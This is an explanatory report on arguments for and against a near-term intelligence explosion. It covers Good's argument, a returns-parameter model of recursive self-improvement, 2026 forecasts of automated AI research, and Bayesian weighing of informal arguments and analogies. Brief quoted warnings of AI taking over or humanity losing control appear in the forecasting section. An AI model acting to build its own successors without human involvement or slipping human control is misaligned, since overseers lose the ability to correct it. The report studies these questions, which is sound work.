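# Informal arguments against a near-term intelligence explosion, and how much they prove

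## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would make one near?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI so effectively that each round of improvement comes faster than the last. The idea dates from 1965, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists still disagree about whether it could happen, when, and how far it would go. Many people, including engineers, doubt that one is near because, in their everyday experience, printers still jam, chatbots make silly mistakes, earlier predictions have failed, and the economy looks much as it did before. How much these observations prove depends on which prediction is being disputed, because "intelligence explosion" can refer to any of several.

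### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
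3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yet he opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building one early.

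The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in a step of Good's argument by explaining why a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. It can design something better than anything people could build, and people built the machine. Chalmers also argued that human-level AI will come before long, AI above the human level soon after, and superintelligence soon after that, unless disaster, disinclination or active prevention intervenes. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI in the next thirty years. One can therefore defend Good's argument without expecting an intelligence explosion soon.

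The argument gives a reason to expect a sequence of better and better machines, but it does not establish how much better each one will be or how long each will take to build. If the improvements kept shrinking, or kept taking longer, every premise would still hold but there would be no explosion. Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought it was the most promising premise for opponents to challenge.

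### Three terms

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps develop better AI, whether by assisting people or by working alone. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term just as broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement therefore need not accelerate, and a company can truthfully report it when no intelligence explosion is under way.

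Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A system that excels in only a few fields does not qualify. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system, learned the board game Go without studying human games and beat the earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players, but it could do nothing else. Definitions differ on how far AI must exceed humans. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* requires only that a system exceed the best humans across nearly all domains, while Chalmers requires a gap at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

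In this report, an intelligence explosion is near-term if it begins by the end of 2030, unless a source sets another date. It need not finish by then, so an explosion that starts in 2030 and takes fifteen years still counts.

### Five claims under one name

Casual debate tends to run together at least five claims:

1. Possibility: an intelligence explosion can happen at all.
2. Timing: one will start soon.
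3. Speed: once started, it will move fast, in months or a few years.
4. Reach: it will carry AI far beyond human ability before it stops.
5. Impact: it will quickly change the world outside the laboratory.

Someone can doubt one of these without doubting the rest. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts how fast and how far the growth would go. He points out that even steady exponential growth may be too slow for what enthusiasts have in mind, since a thousandfold gain would take twenty years if machine intelligence doubled every two. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates a scenario that illustrates the difference between timing and impact. In it, a single AI developer uses fully automated researchers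 internally, and the feedback occurs inside that company.

Later sections match each everyday argument to the claim it attacks. An early 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) shows why this is needed. It observes that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence. Nobody values computing power for its own sake, and efforts to turn it into health or happiness meet sharply diminishing returns. This has some force as an argument against a quick impact, though the parallel is imperfect because people had to find uses for computers, while a superintelligence could look for uses itself.

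This example gives no reason to think an intelligence explosion will start late. It even presupposes that enormous technical growth took place while ordinary life went on. Suppose that automated research takes off inside one company in 2029. Hospitals, courts and offices may look the same that December as they did in January, even though the takeoff has started. Inferring a late start from slow social change requires a further premise, for instance that investors will stop paying for the research if the economic effects stay small. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

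### The feedback condition

Whether recursive self-improvement accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easily fooled fish in the shallows are caught first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the balance between these effects as the returns parameter *r*, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" covers everything that makes AI better apart from hardware: algorithms, training methods, data, and the tools around a model.

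They explain the idea with a toy case. A computer can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months, and if the one after that needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the next doubling needs only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The tipping point, *r* = 1, is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the one before.

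A general rule follows from three assumptions: AI does all the research, research speed is proportional to software efficiency, and computing power is fixed. By the definition of *r*, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. The researchers, however, now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before. Here is the rule at work from a first doubling of 12 months, a round figure for the sake of the sum and no estimate of anything:

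| *r* | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 71% as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | just under 40 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | about 1,000 years |

With *r* = 1, growth is exponential. With *r* = 0.5, the software gains the same absolute amount every year. With *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, after which the software in the model is infinitely good.

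Real software cannot improve without limit, because a fixed stock of chips can perform only so many operations and even a perfect algorithm can extract only so much from them. As software nears that limit, *r* must fall, and at the limit it is zero because further research no longer helps. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a constant from *r* at every doubling. If *r* starts at 2 and the ceiling is twenty doublings above the starting point, a millionfold improvement, the first ten doublings take about 44 months, hardly longer than without a ceiling, and the shortest doubling lasts about five weeks. After that, *r* drops below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. The distance to the real ceiling matters a great deal, but nobody knows what it is. Davidson and Houlden use a range from a millionfold to ten-thousand-trillionfold and say that it relies heavily on guesswork.

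The other assumptions are no more realistic. People still do part of the research, and a part that does not speed up can limit the speed of the whole. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes speed up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up at all, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Research speed is also unlikely to keep pace with efficiency, because twice as many researchers working at once get in each other's way and do less than twice the work. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent in the rule by a number *p*, which is smaller than 1 when parallel work has diminishing returns. If *p* is one half, the 41 months in the example become about 75.

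In reality, computing power is not fixed, and the growing supply of chips would help an explosion along. But past gains in software efficiency came while researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, so the same research effort might achieve less on constant hardware. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

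An *r* below 1 would rule out acceleration in this model, but not a year of rapid progress. Eth and Davidson work through a case with *r* = 0.7 in which full automation has cut the first doubling to one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

So two things would make an explosion near. AI systems would have to take over enough of the research by about 2030 that people no longer set its pace, and *r* would have to be above 1 when they did. Eth and Davidson point out that these are connected, because *r* falls as software approaches its limits and so is more likely to still be above 1 if AI systems take over the research early.

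### How explosive could it be?

The *r* = 2 case is an example of what Ord calls singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In the usual equations, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord argues that this is largely an artefact of treating improvement as continuous, when in practice it happens in discrete cycles. In each cycle, an AI system helps to design a successor, which must be trained before it can start on the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, such as a week, then only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity by that date, however large the gains per cycle.

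For singular growth, the laps must shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total duration stays finite. Laps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, add up to two months. Laps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that laps can become arbitrarily short. Small changes to the tools around a model take seconds, but a better way of training takes months to develop, and a new chipmaking technology takes decades.

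Ord finds a less dramatic course more plausible. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed. It grows faster than exponentially as automation shortens the laps, then settles into a much steeper exponential at machine speed once the laps reach their minimum length, and eventually levels off. Strictly speaking, only the period when the laps are getting shorter is an intelligence explosion, although the steep exponential after it may well bring larger changes. The point where progress levels off matters for reach, and it may fall short of the limits of intelligence as such, because training data may run out or neural networks may have a ceiling of their own. He adds that many of these models describe growth in the efficiency of AI labour, which gives a company more researchers without making any of them cleverer.

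Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth, which heads for infinity at a finite date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look alarming but would still be compatible with growth that is not singular.

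### Two yardsticks

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, introduced by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Scientific American reports a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. That figure is how long the task would take a person, though it is easy to misread as how long the system can keep working. Ord warns that a system could in principle reach an infinite time horizon, meaning perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested, and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

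The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single capability score. The research institute Epoch AI produces it, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. A straight line on such an index does not by itself show that progress is merely steady, because the shape of the line depends on the choice of scale. Princeton CITP emphasized that chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose along a nearly straight line for thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. It suggested that designing better machines might follow the same pattern, in which case there would be no explosion. But Ord notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Over the same period, the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially.

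## When do forecasters and AI companies expect one?

Forecasters have mostly published dates for when AI takes over AI research, and have said much less about the other condition for an explosion, a returns parameter above 1. Their answers range from "it has already happened" to mid-century and beyond. Several changed their forecasts abruptly in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

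### Under way already, or due by about 2028

The earliest date given has already passed. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Earlier in the year he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had both declared the "singularity", a loose term for the point at which AI improves too fast for people to keep up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was only in the foothills of the singularity, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* None of the three offered a test for his claims, so there is little to check.

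Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a more considered post on the same day as Musk. In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that models no longer lack intelligence, but do lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. He named no year. His post followed a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified. Even if it holds up, the gaps Wang lists are in tension with his conclusion that superintelligence is arriving. Experiments take time and computing power however clever the experimenter is, and a shortage of experiments could keep recursive self-improvement from accelerating.

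In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 some AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He made that estimate in May, when he put the chance for 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). His main reason was that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, in which researchers scale a system up, see what breaks, fix it and scale it again. He thought AI could already do much, perhaps all, of that engineering. He did not think it could invent radically new ideas, but he expected it could improve itself more slowly without them.

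In October Clark brought his date forward, writing that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028 (quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*, 2026). He pointed to mathematical results that looked creative and to TasteVal, a new test of "research taste", meaning the judgement needed to design experiments and read their results. Frontier models' efficiency in using computing power for experiments had been doubling on that test about every three months. But Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) pointed out that the quality of their final results was doubling only every 14.6 months. The test also never required the models to choose a problem or train a successor. The three-month figure is therefore good evidence that AI is running experiments more efficiently, but weaker evidence that it will soon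 build its own successors.

AI companies tend to publish targets and trends. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and claims "strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such a target shows what a company is spending money on, and OpenAI will decide what counts as meeting it. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that, if the trend held, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper with a similar but more tentative extrapolation, in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027*, from therandomarchivist's personal newsletter. He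 was describing researchers and models building the next models together, which is recursive self-improvement (RSI) only in the broad sense.

The largest revision came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest single reason for the revision was METR's report, which the group estimated to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.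 Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They tried several ways of getting from that estimate to a date:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
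- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

These results agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, because most of them rely on data from one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how reliable the starting point is. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

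In *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought that many of the people revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Another post on thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who estimated, by extending Anthropic's internal trend, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

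### Around 2030

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts were mostly later than this until November. Near the end of 2025, its model predicted superintelligence in 2034, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave his own date as "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they used. Then coding agents improved faster than the group expected, and in April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

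In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters were quite unsure about them. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

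A simple version of their method produces a date by extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the date is May 2028.

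The result is sensitive to the inputs. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives November 2027. He also treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on today's uplift, because METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downward. If the uplift were 1.04 and the doubling time five months, the excess would have to grow 475-fold, and the date would be spring 2030. So two people who agree about the trend and the threshold can reach dates two years apart if they disagree about how much AI helps programmers today.

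Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, also had a date in this range. In July 2026, its forecast for the first "general AI system" was October 2032, and its forecast on a separate question about "weakly general AI" was August 2028.

### Decades away, or waiting for a new idea

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both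 of the median expert's views would therefore give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, half of 80%, and would reach even odds only some years later.

Other sceptics think the current approach lacks something essential. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. So he can accept that they keep improving and still expect no explosion from them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has put AGI about a decade away because today's agents still lack abilities an employee would need. His date is later than most of those above, but much earlier than the Institute's.

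Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI hype, doubts that any single moment will deserve to be called the singularity, and says that if one does, it won't come this decade. Replying to Altman and Musk, he gave reasons quoted in The Week: employers who boast of replacing staff with AI quietly rehire people, the promised age of abundance has not arrived, and humans can still switch the systems off. These are good reasons to deny that the singularity is here, but much weaker reasons to rule out 2029, because all of them could be true a year before an explosion began. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein went further and denied that there was any risk of superintelligence coming. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she worried instead about the people who control the technology, which is a reason to set different priorities but not evidence about dates.

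### Rapid progress with no explosion

Some writers expect fast AI progress but no explosion. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that an explosion is not imminent because AI automates only short stretches of research and each further gain takes more effort. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The economics blogger Noah Smith summarises both arguments on Noahpinion.

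Smith also presents the opposing case, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Within a few years, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems. Patel attributes this to two features of mathematics that AI research shares: answers are easy to check, and a system can practise thousands of times. He expects progress in algorithms to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. Patel and Naam agree that AI can't yet run the whole research process, but they disagree about whether the remaining parts can be practised and checked like maths problems, and about how quickly research gets harder.

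In early 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball assumed that AI would soon automate much of AI research, but he left open what would follow. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he allowed that automation might only speed up progress within the familiar kind of generative AI, which might matter less than many in the industry believe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. Their forecast is mainly about AI's impact and leaves open when an intelligence explosion might happen.

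### Different dates for different events

The table groups the dated forecasts by event, starting with the least demanding.

| Event | Forecaster and date of statement | Date or probability | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person weeks | Anthropic, June 2026 | 2027 | If the trend holds |
| Research projects lasting months | More than twenty researchers, September 2026 | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
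| Automated coder | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Medians: November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 | As fast as technically feasible |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, 2026 | March 2028 | Company target |
| AI that could build its own successor | Clark, May 2026 | 30% by 2027, at least 60% by end of 2028 | None stated |
| AI that could build its own successor | Clark in NDTV, October 2026 | 2027 more likely than 2028 | None stated |
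| Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Todd on thezvi, November 2026 | End of 2027 | If the trend holds |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz on thezvi, November 2026 | Below 50% for 2027 | None stated |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
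| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | Pooled forecast |
| First "general AI system" | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | Pooled forecast |
| AGI, better than 90th-percentile professionals | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | If it arrives before 2100 |
| Singularity | Marcus in The Week, 2026 | Not this decade | Doubts there will be one moment |

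A predicted date for one of these events can't be used as a prediction for another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at Davos in early 2026 that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months (Observer, *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, 2026). Even if he were right, someone would still have to decide which experiments were worth running, which an automated researcher would do but an automated coder would not. Forecasts on the two Metaculus questions differ by four years, which shows how much the wording matters.

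A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily make people redundant. The AI Futures Project's definition compares AI working without people to people working without AI. A company might get better results from AI alone than from people alone, but the best results from a mixed team, and people could then still limit the pace of research. The arrival of such a researcher also would not settle whether the returns parameter is above 1.

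The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but Amodei and others have publicly called for a slower pace. If companies do slow down and 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, that won't show the forecast was wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

Some prominent statements are not about any of these events. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, said that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, which is a deadline for lawmakers. In November, Lifland worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee responded by complaining that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

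Differing definitions do not explain the whole spread in forecasts, however. Automating all white-collar work is at least roughly as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives AI that can do this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050. The Institute's survey predates METR's report, which may account for some of the gap, but most of it probably reflects disagreement about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Mowshowitz states the assumption behind the early dates, that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build AI that can do everything else. Someone who thinks AI would need years of data, experiments and practice specific to other kinds of work could expect an automated AI researcher in 2028 and AGI decades later.

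### Would steady progress lead to the same place?

Smith argued in November 2026 that whether an explosion is coming matters less than it seems. He reasoned that if an explosion starts at some level of capability, AI will eventually reach that level. Halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which he thinks nobody could bring about. Extra time for safety research might help if progress stayed steady, but he expects an explosion to outpace that research immediately.

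He also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than current progress, or easy to distinguish from it. In about three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Steady progress could also cause sudden economic change. New technologies tend to spread quickly once they become worth adopting for a particular use, and Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery in which productivity jumped and then levelled off. AI might cause many such local jumps without any feedback loop in the laboratory.

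AI could pass human ability at a steady pace even with a returns parameter below 1, so an argument against an explosion isn't necessarily an argument against superintelligence. But steady progress isn't guaranteed. If Garicano and Imas are right that each unit of progress costs more than the last, the trend will continue only while someone keeps paying the rising cost, and without a feedback loop AI may not supply enough research labour to reduce it.

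Smith's first argument also understates the importance of delay. He calls two or five extra years "small potatoes", which is fair if nobody could use them. Mowshowitz thinks people could. He knows of no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives in 2027, and he wants more time to find one. How fast AI improves matters for the same reason. If AI takes ten years to go from matching the best researchers to far surpassing them, people can study each generation of systems before the next arrives. If it takes one year, they may still be testing one generation when the next is already in use.

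## How much can an informal argument or an analogy prove?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion differ by decades, and few people can rerun the models behind them. Most people judge instead by noticing that familiar technology still fails, or by comparing AI with something they understand better. Such informal arguments have no model or systematic measurement behind them, but they can still be evidence. How good the evidence is depends mainly on whether we would expect the observation less often if an explosion were near.

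### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns the answer into a number. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that an explosion is near divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if an explosion is near divided by its probability if one is not. A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate, one above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

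Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone gives an explosion by the end of 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The leading AI systems then go a whole year without improving. Suppose a year like that has a probability of 0.2 if an explosion is near and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 12 and the estimate falls to 1/13, about 7.7%. A friend who started at 60% would end at 33%. The two still disagree about how likely an explosion is, but they agree on how strongly the year without improvement counts against it.

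The strength of a piece of evidence depends on both probabilities, though it is easy to look at only one. If an observation has a 95% chance of occurring when no explosion is near and a 90% chance when one is, the first number alone makes it seem like excellent evidence for the sceptic. But the ratio of the second number to the first is about 0.95, so the observation lowers the estimate of a near-term explosion only from 20% to 19%.

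The rule also implies that if a standstill would lower the estimate, a year without one must raise it. In the example, a year of improvement has a probability of 0.8 if an explosion is near and 0.4 if it is not, so it doubles the odds of a near explosion and raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. Anyone who counts jammed printers as evidence against an explosion must therefore count reliable printers as at least slight evidence for one. Anyone who finds that absurd probably doubts an explosion for some other reason.

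### Adding weak arguments together

Suppose a sceptic has five arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 (another invented figure). One alone lowers the 20% estimate only to 16.7%. If the five are independent, their ratios multiply to about 0.33 and the estimate falls to about 7.6%, which is about the same effect as the year-long standstill.

Independence here means that, once we know whether an explosion is near, learning one of the observations makes the others no more or less likely. Everyday arguments often fail this condition. Suppose the five observations are a jammed printer, a bank website that rejects a valid password, a smart speaker that mishears, a satnav that recommends a closed road and an app that crashes. All five may reflect one fact, that companies sell products before they are reliable. If so, the other four add nothing to the first, and the estimate stays at 16.7%.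 Most real collections of arguments fall between independence and complete overlap. We can weigh each new observation by asking how surprising it would be, under each hypothesis, to someone who already knew the earlier ones.

Arguments for an explosion can overlap in the same way. For example, the AI Futures Project has four ways of arriving at a date, but they rely mostly on one company's data. Selection is also a problem, because anyone who sets out to collect technical failures will find as many as they like, and the length of the list will mostly reflect how long they looked.

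A bad argument should not count at all. The AI researcher François Chollet wrote an essay calling an intelligence explosion impossible, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a response. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument, and that one should add up only the valid support. By the same reasoning, refuting a sceptic's argument should only return our estimate of an explosion's likelihood to what it was before we heard the argument.

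### What makes an analogy strong

In an argument from analogy, two things are alike in some known respects and the first has a further feature, so the second probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting the similarities is not a good way to judge such an argument. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities support his conclusion only if they have something to do with why Earth has life. There is also no agreed way to count similarities, and an advocate will naturally list more of them than a critic would.

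Some similarities even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But freezing temperatures hinder life, so the closer resemblance makes the argument weaker.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that an analogy is acceptable only if the features the two cases share are causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature we want to infer. The new case must also not be known to lack anything essential to the familiar one. For example, physicists learned a great deal about heat by comparing it with a flowing fluid, but later discovered that heat is not conserved. Because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable. She also required the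 two cases to share observable properties, but mathematics and physics contain many good analogies between things that look nothing alike.

Even her causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and this attraction, but the correlation was strong, and he rightly concluded that the guess should be tested, writing "Let the experiment be made."

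The philosopher Paul Bartha loosened Hesse's conditions in 2010. He requires the familiar case to contain a clear connection between the shared features and the one we infer. The connection can be causal, but it can also be of another kind, such as a mathematical proof. There must also be no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that breaks this connection in the new case. Other differences don't undermine the analogy. For everyday arguments about AI, the connection will nearly always have to be causal, because nobody has a proof and there are no past intelligence explosions to show a correlation.

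An analogy that meets both conditions may still prove little. Its premises are usually things everybody already knew, so they provide no new observation for updating by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way around this, which is to treat a good analogy as a reason to give a hypothesis a starting probability worth taking seriously. Any further support then has to come from evidence. People typically turn to analogies in fields they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, and the study of intelligence explosions is such a field.

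### The nuclear chain reaction

Analogies that favour an explosion have to meet the same standard, and the nuclear chain reaction is the obvious one to test. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. The reaction grows if each fission causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. In AI research, better AI would help to build still better AI, and the returns parameter *r* also has a tipping point at 1. Uranium and software have almost nothing else in common, but this doesn't count against the analogy. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy as requiring the same system of relations, whether or not the things related are alike.

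MIRI used the comparison with a fission weapon for a modest purpose. Chollet had pointed out that feedback loops are everywhere, for example in robots that make better robots, and that in practice they run into bottlenecks. MIRI replied that some loops run much faster than others, and that the parts of a fission weapon interact on a far shorter timescale than human neurons do. This one example is enough to show that a new feedback loop won't necessarily be slow just because familiar ones are.

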